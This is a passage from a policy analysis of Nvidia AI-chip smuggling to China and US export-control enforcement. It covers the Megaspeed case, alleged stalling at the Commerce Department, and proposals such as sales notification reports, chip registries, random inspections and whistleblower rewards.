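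McGuire argues that the controls are working, because Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 even if it made 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimates. This is good evidence that China can't replace Nvidia's chips with its own, largely because of separate controls on chipmaking equipment, but weaker evidence that the ban on selling chips is working. If each Huawei chip has 60 per cent of the performance of an H100, as DeepSeek estimates, those 800,000 chips would equal 480,000 H100s, the same as Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025.

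The disagreement is about what each policy would change. "China gets them anyway" is a good argument for relaxing the controls only if legal sales would add little to what smugglers already bring in. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the 3.4 million chips that companies asked to sell in six months are more than twice the top of Epoch AI's range for all smuggling through 2025. Some requests may overlap, but permitting anything close to that number would add far more chips than it replaced. The case for stricter enforcement depends on more spending stopping a good part of the trade, but nobody has measured how much BIS's spending has stopped so far.

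### How precise the figure has to be

Officials can make some of these decisions with very rough numbers. Grunewald and Fist calculated that raising BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million would pay for itself if it led to civil penalties for smuggling 2,100 H100s a year. Their lowest plausible figure for smuggling in 2024 is about 17,000 chips, so there would be enough smuggling to penalise. The calculation doesn't show whether BIS could find the smugglers and collect the money.

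The decision on H200 sales needs a more precise estimate of smuggling. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 but fall well below its upper limit. It would be reasonable to expect these sales to mostly replace smuggled chips if the upper limit is right, but not if the lower limit is.

Judging enforcement is the most demanding use of smuggling estimates. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for 2025 runs from 189,000 to 1.3 million H100e. If BIS halved smuggling from the median, the new figure of 240,000 would still be inside that interval, so an estimate of this kind could miss even a very successful year of enforcement.

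But detecting a change doesn't require knowing the total. A survey that found a quarter of the chips on sale every year would understate the total but still show the trend. Case counts can't show the trend, because better policing changes the proportion found. Regular records of what buyers paid for the same server, and how long they waited for it, would be more useful than another estimate of the total.

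## Is missing data what holds enforcement back?

Grunewald and Fist argue that enforcement fails largely because officials and companies lack information, but there are at least four other explanations. If BIS already knows who many of the smugglers are and doesn't pursue them, a new reporting rule would mostly add records that officials don't use.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
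|---|---|
| Officials lack data (the CNAS claim) | They learn of big schemes late or by luck, and act soon after they get names and records |
| Officials don't act on what they have | Cases with names in them sit for months, and action follows bad publicity instead of new evidence |
| Too little money and staff | Delays everywhere, worst in small cases, which shrink as the budget grows |
| Foreign jurisdiction | Cases stall when agents need evidence or arrests abroad, but steps BIS can take from Washington stay quick |
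| Diplomacy with Beijing | Action against companies with Chinese links slows around summits and trade talks |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same case. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, is the best case for telling them apart because the government has published dates for its investigation and some of the people involved have testified.

Megaspeed went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced US chips in three years, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). It has reportedly acquired $4.6 to $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware since 2023 (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026)). Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe*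 (2026) gives a total of $13.3 billion for contracts, but Megaspeed may not have received everything it signed for. Those records do not show that any of the hardware reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### From suspicion to inspection

The official chronology comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November 2026:

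- **2024:** Commerce opened an investigation into Megaspeed after its monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.
- **May 2025:** Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed its chief executive.
- **After the inspection:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

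Officials already had a name in 2024, but they presumably lacked proof of where the chips were going, which is close to what Grunewald and Fist mean by "detailed data".

It is less clear why investigators took so long to ask Nvidia for its records. Depending on when in 2024 they started, they waited between four and 17 months. They may have worried that Nvidia would alert its customer, or they may have been too busy, since BIS's field agents had about 23 cases each. But asking an American company for sales records takes little effort and doesn't require a foreign government's help, so at this step BIS was missing data partly because it had not asked for it.

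The companies also knew different things at different times. Supermicro allegedly put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, when BIS had been suspicious for at least two months. Nvidia did not stop selling until June, within weeks of the records request. This supports the CNAS claim, at least for companies, because a seller stopped selling after it learned of the government's suspicions.

How much Nvidia knew before then is in dispute. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee. In December 2026 he told the committee that he had read reports of smuggling by Megaspeed as early as May 2025, according to a second-hand summary by Repocharts, *Lutnick Reportedly Blocked Nvidia Chip Smuggling Probes at Commerce* (2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026),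 maintains that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, but the reports were still some evidence even if he did not believe them. By the hearing he had changed his mind about smuggling in general, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

### The inquiry stops at Commerce

The departments have not said what the June inspection found. In August 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed the Commerce investigators to ask about the case. He told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS and their superior, had allowed Nvidia to contact them, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia could taint the case.

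Commerce disputes part of this. A Commerce official said that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand and that he told the agents to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026). Teter told two House committees on 2 December 2026 that he had got in touch after learning that Singaporean authorities had questioned Megaspeed's chief executive, and that he wanted to know what was happening and whether Nvidia could help.

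Commerce stopped working on the case in late 2025. Sources told The New York Times that officials moved it to the Justice Department to protect it from any appearance of influence. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a compilation of press reports, adds that Commerce paused at the Justice Department's request. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows that Nvidia asked anyone to drop the case. But civil and criminal export cases often proceed at the same time, so the transfer alone doesn't explain why Commerce stopped.

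Singapore was meanwhile running its own inquiry. It asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. The obstacle here was that the United States did not share what it had. Foreign jurisdiction was not the main problem, since Singaporean officers had joined the inspection and were asking Washington for more help.

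### The 50,000 chips

The strongest support for the CNAS claim is the gap Bloomberg found between the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had imported and the roughly 86,000 Nvidia had catalogued on site. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A year later Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had given US officials a count of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners that was 50,000 too low (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*).

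These are probably the same 50,000 chips, since 136,000 minus 50,000 is 86,000. If so, Nvidia may have checked the warehouses against an incomplete list and correctly reported that everything on the list was there. An inspector using that list would have passed Megaspeed too, even if all of the other 50,000 chips had gone to China. At this step the company and the government didn't know about the gap, and a full record of sales by server makers would have shown it to them. Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware, but its account is disputed.

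A second Bloomberg finding fits the CNAS claim less well. According to Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc cites, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. That was five months after the inspection and after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed. Nvidia says Commerce has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but at about $45,000 per chip, the November imports look more like new systems. Another company may have sold them, since Nvidia's no-sell list doesn't bind every server maker or reseller that has its chips.

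Nvidia also said that month that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and was told no. That is an odd question about a customer Nvidia had already banned, unless it asked before June or wanted to resume sales. If Nvidia's account is accurate, the government gave this answer even though it had suspected Megaspeed since 2024.

An Entity List entry would have covered other sellers too. Nothing public shows that the GB300s went on to China, so we can't count them as smuggled. But the government could have stopped that shipment without knowing more about where the earlier chips were.

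### Seventeen months to the Entity List

Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to Mollman. That was 17 months after the inspection and six days after the joint statement, during a public scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had backed a listing for months (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case*, 2026). He also accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China (AFP in The Express Tribune, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, 2026). Asked about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, President Trump said, "He might have delayed it" (Public Trust Tracker).

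Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that Commerce should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began. That standard seems too strict. Many companies that look suspicious are honest, and a listing can ruin a cloud company that depends on US chips. BIS could reasonably have wanted more evidence in 2024.

By the second half of 2025 this defence was much weaker. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a target, but BIS agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, and a listing doesn't require courtroom proof. The government has not pointed to any new evidence that arrived in November 2026, when the case drew public attention. It may have had undisclosed reasons for waiting, such as a request from prosecutors, but the departments mentioned none in their statement. Based on what is known, the obstacle at this step was mostly a failure to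 act.

The criminal case is different because prosecutors would have to prove what Megaspeed knew and agreed to, and much of the evidence is probably in Asia. A slow prosecution is therefore not a sign that anyone held it back. Prosecutors had not charged the company by 8 December 2026, when they charged a Chinese businessman who had allegedly worked on its behalf. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle how many chips are still in place, if outsiders can check the results.

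### Claims of interference at Commerce

Megaspeed may not have been the only case that stalled. On 3 December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported allegations by former officials and other insiders that Commerce Secretary Lutnick and senior aides had obstructed investigations of Nvidia chips going to China. According to the extract in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), dozens of investigations "ground virtually to a halt" in 2025, and frustrated investigators began passing cases to the FBI.

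According to Repocharts, one source in the same report said senior officials cut down "50 or 60 investigations" after meetings with Huang and Teter. Others said Kessler and Lutnick had held up inquiries into foreign companies suspected of reselling chips. The two allegedly discouraged inquiries into Megaspeed, among others.

Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). The joint statement defends the government's record in more detail. It credits the Megaspeed investigation to Commerce's "excellent work" under Lutnick and says prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. It also says penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold.

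These figures are weak evidence against the allegation. The largest penalties were not for smuggled AI chips. The Justice Department brings the criminal charges, so if Commerce's agents were giving their leads to the FBI, charges could rise while cases inside Commerce came to nothing. We would therefore expect this number of prosecutions whether or not the allegation is true.

But the allegations are hard to check. The sources are anonymous, and some may be unhappy with how Lutnick ran the department. In an earlier CBS News report, *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging" as well as inaction. Senior officials also close investigations for good reasons, and a list of 50 or 60 could include many weak ones. Bessent's complaint carries more weight because he made it openly, against a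 fellow cabinet member, but it was about Megaspeed, not dozens of cases.

Congressional testimony has not yet settled the matter. Teter said he did not believe he had encouraged Commerce to list Megaspeed or discouraged it from doing so. After his transcript came out on 7 December, two Republican committee chairmen said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic systems for complying with export controls. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

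Lutnick is due to testify to the same committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear (Lotz and Pantazi, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*, 2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department is not investigating Lutnick (EconoTimes, *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls*, 2026). The most useful evidence would be the case files, with the dates when agents asked to take a step and the answers they got.

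### Money, borders and Beijing

Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies raises the other three explanations in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026). He contrasts the $122 million he says the federal government spent on export enforcement in 2025 with a single alleged scheme worth $2.5 billion. Kessler, however, gives $122 million as BIS's enforcement budget for fiscal 2026.

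Lack of staff probably explains a good deal about small cases and unread tips, and it might explain the slow start on Megaspeed. It doesn't explain the 17 months before the listing, because by then agents had done the resource-intensive work, including an inspection in Singapore, and four other agencies were asking for the result. If the CBS account is right that superiors stopped cases, having more agents would also have led to more stopped cases.

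Burnham says jurisdiction is one of the things that make smuggling cases complex, and borders do limit whom the United States can arrest and what it can inspect, above all in China. But foreign authorities have been more willing to act than this explanation suggests. Singapore helped with Megaspeed, and Taiwan brought its own charges over the B300 servers, some of which authorities intercepted. This was not enough, since 74 servers still got through, worth $300 to $370 million at the $4 to $5 million each that Morales reports. BIS could also have put Megaspeed on its own list without any foreign government's consent.

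The evidence that diplomacy holds back individual cases is thinner. Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, Burnham warned against dropping prosecutions to win trade concessions, but he did not report finding that this had happened. Prosecutors had just charged six people in three weeks, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. No public evidence ties the delay over Megaspeed to Beijing. Diplomacy has affected the rules more visibly. In November 2025, BIS suspended its restrictions on subsidiaries of listed companies as part of a trade truce with China.

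### One known company and many unknown ones

Defenders of the CNAS claim can reply that Megaspeed is a poor guide to the rest of the trade. It bought 136,000 chips, so officials could hardly miss it, but BIS may never open a file on a front company that orders 200 servers and closes after six months. We can see officials fail to act only on schemes they know about, and frustrated agents can't tell CBS about a scheme nobody has noticed. The public evidence therefore makes inaction look more important, relative to officials' ignorance, than it is.

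This is a good reply because even if all 50,000 missing chips went to China, they would be only about a sixth of the smuggled computing power in Epoch AI's median estimate. The main evidence against the reply is the claim about 50 or 60 investigations, which would mean that officials knew about many more suspects than those in the six investigations that led to charges.

Whether data or action matters more depends on numbers that nobody outside the government has. For officials to stop or punish a scheme, they have to know about it, have enough evidence and decide to act. These chances multiply. In this invented example, two very different agencies get almost the same result:

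| | Agency that knows little | Agency that acts little |
|---|---|---|
| Schemes it knows about | 25% | 60% |
| Share of those with enough evidence | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those it acts on | 50% | 20% |
| **Schemes it acts against** | **6%** | **6%** |
| If it knew about every scheme | 25% | 10% |
| If it acted whenever it had enough evidence | 13% | 30% |

An agency that lacks data and an agency held back by its leadership or by interference can bring the same small number of cases, so the number alone doesn't show which problem an agency has. Better data would help the first agency most, while the second mainly needs different leadership or less interference. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist described an agency much like the first. The Megaspeed case and the CBS allegations suggest that BIS had some of the second agency's problems that year, but they don't show to what extent.

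The two problems are also connected, because better shared data makes inaction harder to hide. If Congress could see that a company had imported 50,000 more chips than anyone could find, its members could ask what BIS was doing about it.

Megaspeed also shows the limits of this. At least four agencies outside Commerce knew enough to spend months pressing for a listing, and Bloomberg was asking Nvidia about missing chips a year before the listing happened. Better data would have made it harder for Commerce to answer those agencies. As long as Nvidia could say that its checks had found all the chips, anyone arguing for a listing had to rely on suspicion. With a complete sales record, they could have pointed to a number and asked Commerce to explain it.

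## What records and reports would fill the gap?

The notification requirement that Grunewald and Fist recommend is the closest proposal to a complete sales record. Sellers would have to tell BIS whenever a large batch of controlled servers changed owner or location abroad, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. BIS could impose the requirement under its existing powers, because the EAR already has a part for special reports. Grunewald and Fist adapted their draft from a reporting requirement for thermal imaging cameras.

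### The notification requirement

The draft applies once more than 100 items have changed owner or location within three months, if a foreign place or company is involved. The items are those under ECCN 4A090, meaning servers and circuit boards that contain AI chips. Moving a server between two buildings of the same company counts, but leasing it to someone doesn't. The previous owner files the report, with the purchase order if there is one and a spreadsheet that lists for each item:

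- the serial number, product name and ECCN
- whether the owner has declared it lost
- the new owner's name, address and telephone number
- the same details for whoever owns or runs the place it is going to
- the dates when the transaction should begin and end

The serial number has to be the most tamper-resistant one an inspector can read on the device, because the Supermicro defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers.

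Grunewald and Fist expect the reporting burden to be minor. Large sellers probably track most of this information already and could automate the reports, while small ones sell so little that they could fill in the spreadsheet by hand. The database would also be fairly small. Suppose half of the 4 to 5 million AI chips that Huang expected Nvidia to make in 2025 went abroad in eight-chip servers, and each server changed hands three times. At one row per transfer, the database would have 750,000 to 940,000 rows, few enough to fit in one Excel sheet.

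### Following one batch through three sales

In this invented example, a server maker sells 320 servers, with 2,560 chips, and they pass through two more sales:

| Sale | Who reports | Where the database then puts the servers | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: server maker to distributor | Server maker | Distributor's warehouse in Singapore | 30 April |
| April: distributor to reseller | Distributor | Reseller's warehouse in Kuala Lumpur | 31 May |
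| May: reseller to cloud company | Reseller | Cloud company's data centre in Johor | 30 June |

If the distributor doesn't file its report, BIS will notice when the reseller files the next one, because the reseller will be selling 320 servers that the database still lists as the distributor's. BIS can then ask both companies what happened.

Now suppose all three reports arrive, and in June the cloud company sends 200 of the servers to Shenzhen without telling anyone. The database still shows 320 servers in Johor. BIS can't tell a move that nobody reported from no move at all, so the missing report raises no alarm by itself. Something else has to contradict the record:

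- An inspector in Johor asks for the 320 serial numbers and finds only 120. The cloud company is the last recorded owner and has to explain.
- The cloud company buys 400 more servers from another distributor for the same data centre. The database now has 720 servers at a site with enough power for 350, which neither distributor could have seen from its own sales.
- A company in another country sends one of the servers in for repair, and the server maker reports the serial number to BIS.

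The reseller might instead divert the 200 servers itself and sell only 120 to the cloud company. The diverted servers would then stay on record as stock in Kuala Lumpur. Few resellers would leave tens of millions of dollars' worth of servers in a warehouse for a year, so BIS could look for servers that stay listed as stock for that long.

Sales reports would usually come too late to stop a shipment. Grunewald and Fist describe the deadline as a month, but their draft gives sellers until the end of the month after the sale, so a sale on 1 March needn't be reported until 30 April. The Supermicro defendants allegedly moved $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks. The reports would be more useful for identifying a front company before its next order.

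### Lies, split orders and companies out of reach

The cloud company could also file a false report claiming that it sold the 200 servers to a real data centre company in Thailand. The Thai company might never find out, because under the draft only the previous owner reports. BIS could prevent this by making buyers confirm each delivery, but that would roughly double the number of reports. Prosecutors could at least charge the cloud company with lying, as in Singapore's fraud case. The company could instead report the servers as lost, but losing 200 at once would be likely to prompt an inspection.

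Smugglers could try to stay under the threshold. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, 100 servers a quarter is 3,200 chips a year. How easily they could do this depends on whose transfers count towards the 100, which the draft leaves unclear. If BIS adds up everything a seller sends abroad, a distributor would have to report all 300 servers in an order even if the smuggler split it among five front companies. The smuggler would need to buy from several small distributors instead. If BIS counts each buyer separately, five front companies buying 60 servers each from the same distributor would stay under the threshold.

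Known cases suggest that the threshold would catch the biggest orders and miss many others:

| Order or shipment | Size | Over 100 items? |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged order for Shao through Japan | Over 1,000 servers | Yes |
| Order in the name of a Thai company | 750 servers | Yes |
| $120 million order through Malaysia | About 300 servers | Yes |
| Alleged Taiwanese scheme | 130 servers | Only if they count together |
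| Hao Global's first order | 60 boards | No |
| Servers seized in Kuala Lumpur | 30 servers | No |

Small quantities of chips can matter too. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a response to BIS's 2023 chip rule, estimated that training a cutting-edge general model took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, but that specialised models, for tasks such as writing code or predicting protein sequences, needed only tens to hundreds. A buyer could get enough chips for a specialised model without anyone filing a report. BIS could lower the reporting threshold to ten items, but small distributors would then have to report routine sales.

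BIS can't easily fine a Malaysian reseller that refuses to report, but it can put the reseller on the Entity List and advise Nvidia to cut off its supply. That is a serious threat to a distributor that wants to stay in business, but not to a front company that plans to close in six months. Even if the front company is dishonest, the company that sold it the servers has to report the front company's name and address and the servers' serial numbers.

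The draft leaves a bigger gap for front companies in the United States, because it does not cover sales between two American companies. Hsu told Lenovo that his first order was for a US customer, so Lenovo would have had nothing to report even if the order had been larger. ALX and Janford were American companies too. Only the smuggler would have had a duty to report, when the chips left the country. BIS could extend the requirement to domestic sales, but it would then cover every large American data centre.

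There is no public sign that BIS has taken up the proposal. Under its November 2026 rule, BIS will collect some of the same information through licence applications for five countries and reports on exempt sales there. But this information will cover only certain sales in those countries, not every change in a server's ownership.

### A registry with random inspections

The notification requirement is a simpler version of a 2024 CNAS recommendation, which combined a chip registry with random inspections. The registry would hold much the same information, and the inspections would check whether it was true. Inspections would therefore catch the case that reports alone miss, in which the last owner sends the servers away without reporting it.

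Random inspections could also measure how much smuggling there is, as random tax audits do for tax evasion. Almost nothing else measures it. Suppose the registry lists 100,000 servers abroad, and BIS picks 500 at random, tries to visit them all and finds that 25 are gone. That is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3.1 to 6.9 per cent, or 25,000 to 55,000 chips at eight per server. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, compared with more than five times for Epoch AI's estimate.

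An inspector could check a site without counting every server by asking to see ten whose serial numbers are chosen at random from the registry. If half the servers are missing, the inspector will find at least one missing 99.9 per cent of the time. If only a tenth are missing, the chance falls to 65 per cent. The inspector has to choose the numbers and see the machines running, because otherwise dummy servers could pass the inspection.

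The inspections are much more expensive than the database. Five hundred randomly chosen servers could be at hundreds of sites, and BIS made only about 1,440 end-use checks in fiscal 2024 for all kinds of goods. Visiting fewer sites and checking more servers at each would be cheaper but less precise. BIS would also need permission from the host governments. The result would cover only registered servers, so it would leave out whatever American front companies had bought in the United States.

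### Checks by the companies

Chip companies can collect information about their customers without waiting for a new rule. Grunewald and Fist want Nvidia and other sellers to investigate buyers more thoroughly and require their distributors to do the same. Some companies already go beyond common industry measures by using software to look for signs of smuggling or letting employees report it anonymously. Under their proposal, companies would share their plans confidentially with BIS and Congress, and BIS would periodically verify that companies were following the plans, including by reviewing records of past customer checks.

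Companies would bear most of the cost. Grunewald and Fist think the companies can afford it, since Nvidia made a profit of about $30 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Small distributors have far less to spend. Grunewald and Fist also doubt that the voluntary measures some companies have adopted will reduce smuggling dramatically.

On 30 November 2026, in the week that Huang was due to face questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China, Nvidia announced a larger programme. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* made the same connection. Its main parts are:

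- Cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips.
- Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.
- A new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board.
- A new national security team, with staff who have worked in government, will deal with the intelligence agencies.

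Nvidia's board had already set up a standing committee on export controls that month.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The new requirement should increase the number covered, and it applies to companies like Megaspeed. But a reseller, or a front company that claims to run its own data centre, may not count as a neocloud. Nvidia describes the tool as one customers use for BIS audits, which suggests that BIS would see the data only when it asks.

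A company's own checks also depend on who runs them. A compliance officer who reports to the board has some protection from sales staff, but Liaw sat on Supermicro's board. A better audit of Nvidia's own sales or a new compliance officer might not have found the 50,000 chips reportedly missing from Nvidia's count for Megaspeed.

### Certified distributors and tracked shipping

Harithas's plan for certified distributors and approved carriers would record how chips travel instead of who owns them. Sellers would tag each consignment at the point of sale, and digital waybills would show who carried it and where, which the notification requirement would not. Reports of late or missing consignments would also arrive sooner than a monthly spreadsheet, giving officials a better chance of making a spot check in time.

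Under the proposed scheme, someone would have to vet the distributors and carriers, and honest buyers would probably pay more for shipping if fewer companies could offer it. BIS could perhaps impose the scheme by making the use of approved carriers a condition of licences, but requiring them for every sale would need a new rule.

Certification works best against strangers. Supermicro would surely have qualified as a certified seller, and a genuine distributor can have a dishonest manager.

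Harithas also recommends regional units that would combine BIS experts with officers on loan from local customs authorities. These units could compare a Malaysian export declaration with the original American sale, which neither side can easily do alone. They might also make it easier for a country like Singapore to get American help with a case like Megaspeed. The units would depend on governments that may not want to share their companies' records, especially after BIS put several of their countries on its high-risk list.

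### BIS and the intelligence agencies

Smugglers don't report who finances them, but intercepted messages or bank transfers could show that several apparently unrelated buyers answer to one person. Grunewald and Fist propose a permanent joint team of BIS enforcement staff and intelligence analysts, probably in the existing Export Control Enforcement Center. The team would track smuggling networks, look for weak points in the distribution chain, and help with cases about past shipments. The commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence could set it up by agreement, without a new law.

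The team would cost relatively little, but it would take analysts away from other work. Getting its information into a form that companies and courts can use would be harder. BIS could sometimes pass on just a name, or use the secret report to identify bank records that it can obtain openly.

It is not publicly known whether anything like this exists. Nvidia's new national security team could become a channel for warnings about customers, but a government that is also investigating how Nvidia's chips reached China might hesitate to share much with the team.

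### Rewards for informants

People inside a smuggling network or a server maker know things that forms will not record. An anonymous tip led to Singapore's arrests over $390 million worth of servers, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, and a tip about pallets in New Jersey helped expose the smuggling in the Hao Global case. Neither case shows how many more people would come forward if they were paid.

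The model is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. It has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, an average of about $5 million each. Grunewald and Fist calculate from these percentages that the tips led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS cites tentative evidence that the programme has reduced fraud and insider trading.

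Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a similar programme at BIS, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in April 2025. It passed the Senate unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) includes these terms:

- Informants get 10 to 30 per cent of the fine that the government actually collects.
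- Foreigners can claim, but people on the Entity List and certain other blacklists can't.
- BIS has 60 days to decide whether a report is credible, and must open a formal investigation if it is.
- BIS must update informants at least every 90 days, though it can leave out sensitive details.
- An employee whose employer retaliates can sue for reinstatement and double back pay.
- Fines that result from tips go into a fund, which pays for the awards and the programme.

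Because rewards are a share of the amount collected, they depend on how much the government can recover. A tip that led to a fine as large as Applied Materials' $252 million would earn $25 million to $76 million. A tip about a Malaysian front company with $10 million in reachable assets would earn at most $3 million, and one about a company with no reachable assets would earn nothing. IAPS acknowledges this limit but points out that many server makers and distributors are headquartered in the United States, and that foreign companies often have assets or customers there. Rewards should therefore work best on employees of large companies, which is useful if the Supermicro charges are typical.

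The bill's programme is supposed to reward information that leads to fines or forfeitures, but its rules for calculating an award mention only fines. Under those rules, the person who reported the New Jersey warehouse might have received little for helping the government seize chips, unless a fine followed.

The bill also limits claims by people who learn of a violation through compliance or audit work, though they may be the best informed. They can generally claim only if they reported the violation inside the company at least 120 days earlier, or had good reason to think that the company was obstructing an investigation or that waiting would cause serious financial harm. The waiting period gives companies a chance to fix problems, but servers can leave in three weeks, long before it ends. An employee who suspected that a "friendly" auditor was hiding missing servers could probably use the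 obstruction exception.

Agents already have too many tips, and more would add to their work. IAPS answers that insiders bring documents and context, so their leads should be quicker to pursue than most, and that BIS has more money than before. The 60-day deadline could also make it harder for officials to delay acting on a credible case. It wouldn't force them to finish, since the bill requires only that they conclude an investigation in a "reasonable amount of time".

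IAPS is more worried that BIS would have a reason to seek undeserved fines, because it can spend the fund on enforcement generally once it has paid all outstanding awards. IAPS recommended limiting the fund to paying awards and running the programme, but the Senate's version kept the broader use. The Senate's version also has no minimum fine, although Grunewald and Fist had suggested a $1 million floor to keep out trivial reports.

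A Treasury programme already pays for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, some of which involve smuggled technology. But it pays only if the Treasury or Justice Department takes action, so a tip that leads only to a civil fine from BIS earns no reward.

The Senate's rewards bill still needs to pass the House. A House committee reported out its own version on 22 April 2026 (Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). After the Senate vote, the House held the Senate's text at the desk and had not yet sent it to a committee (WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The annual defence bill offered another route to passage. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, backed adding a group of chip bills to it (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). By 8 December the House version of the defence bill included three chip bills,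 but not the rewards bill (AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

#### Private lawsuits

Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to let private individuals sue export violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. If the Justice Department declined to take over a case, the person who brought it could continue alone. The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, already allows such suits, known as qui tam. In fiscal 2022 they made up about 70 per cent of the cases under that law and brought in about 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion recovered.

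Private lawsuits are the only proposal here that doesn't rely on BIS to act. If the allegations about stalled investigations at Commerce are right, an insider who had given BIS good evidence in 2025 could have sued instead, had the law allowed it. But a badly timed suit could alert smugglers while agents were still watching them, and companies would have to defend themselves against weak claims. Collecting from a front company in Malaysia would also be as hard for a plaintiff as for BIS. The bill that passed the Senate does not authorize these lawsuits.

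### What each source would add

| Source | Scale | Geography | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification requirement | Reported transfers abroad, but not chips that vanish afterwards | Declared locations | Declared owners, including front companies |
| Registry and random inspections | Share of registered chips that are missing | Countries where chips go missing | Last recorded owner |
| Company checks and audits | Little | Customers' sites | Direct customers and their owners |
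| Certified distributors and tracked shipping | Consignments lost on the way | Routes | Distributors and carriers |
| Joint intelligence team | Estimates, probably secret | Routes, including the last leg | Organisers and financiers |
| Rewards and private lawsuits | Very little, because tips are not a random sample | One route at a time | Names, messages and motives |

Industry's main public objection so far has been to tracking. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills in the House defence package, would require a way to check where chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom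 America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. The objection is much weaker against spreadsheets of serial numbers than against signals from chips.

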